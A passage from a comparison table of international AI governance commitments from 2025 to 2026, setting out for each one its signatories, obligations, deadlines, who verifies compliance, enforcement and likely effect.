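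| **Hiroshima reporting framework**, 2025 | 20 organisations by September 2025 | Answer a public questionnaire on risk | Regular updates | Nobody verifies the answers | Nothing | Answers that readers can compare |
| **Paris summit statement**, 2025 | About 60 countries; not the US or UK | Broad principles on inclusive AI | None | Nobody | Nothing | Little on safety |
| **New Delhi declaration**, 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the US and China | Spread the benefits of AI | None | Nobody | Nothing | Perhaps more testing across languages |
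| **White House accord**, September 2026 | Six companies; not Microsoft or Amazon | Controls, internal team, outside auditor, board committee | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Auditors the companies hire | No legal penalty; possible White House pressure | Too early to say; perhaps most at Meta |
| **Paris Declaration**, November 2026 | Nine countries and nine companies on the Dutch list of 10 November; not the US, China, Google or Meta | Disclosure, outside testing "where appropriate", means of shutdown, whistleblower channels | None | Nobody yet | Nothing | Too early to say |
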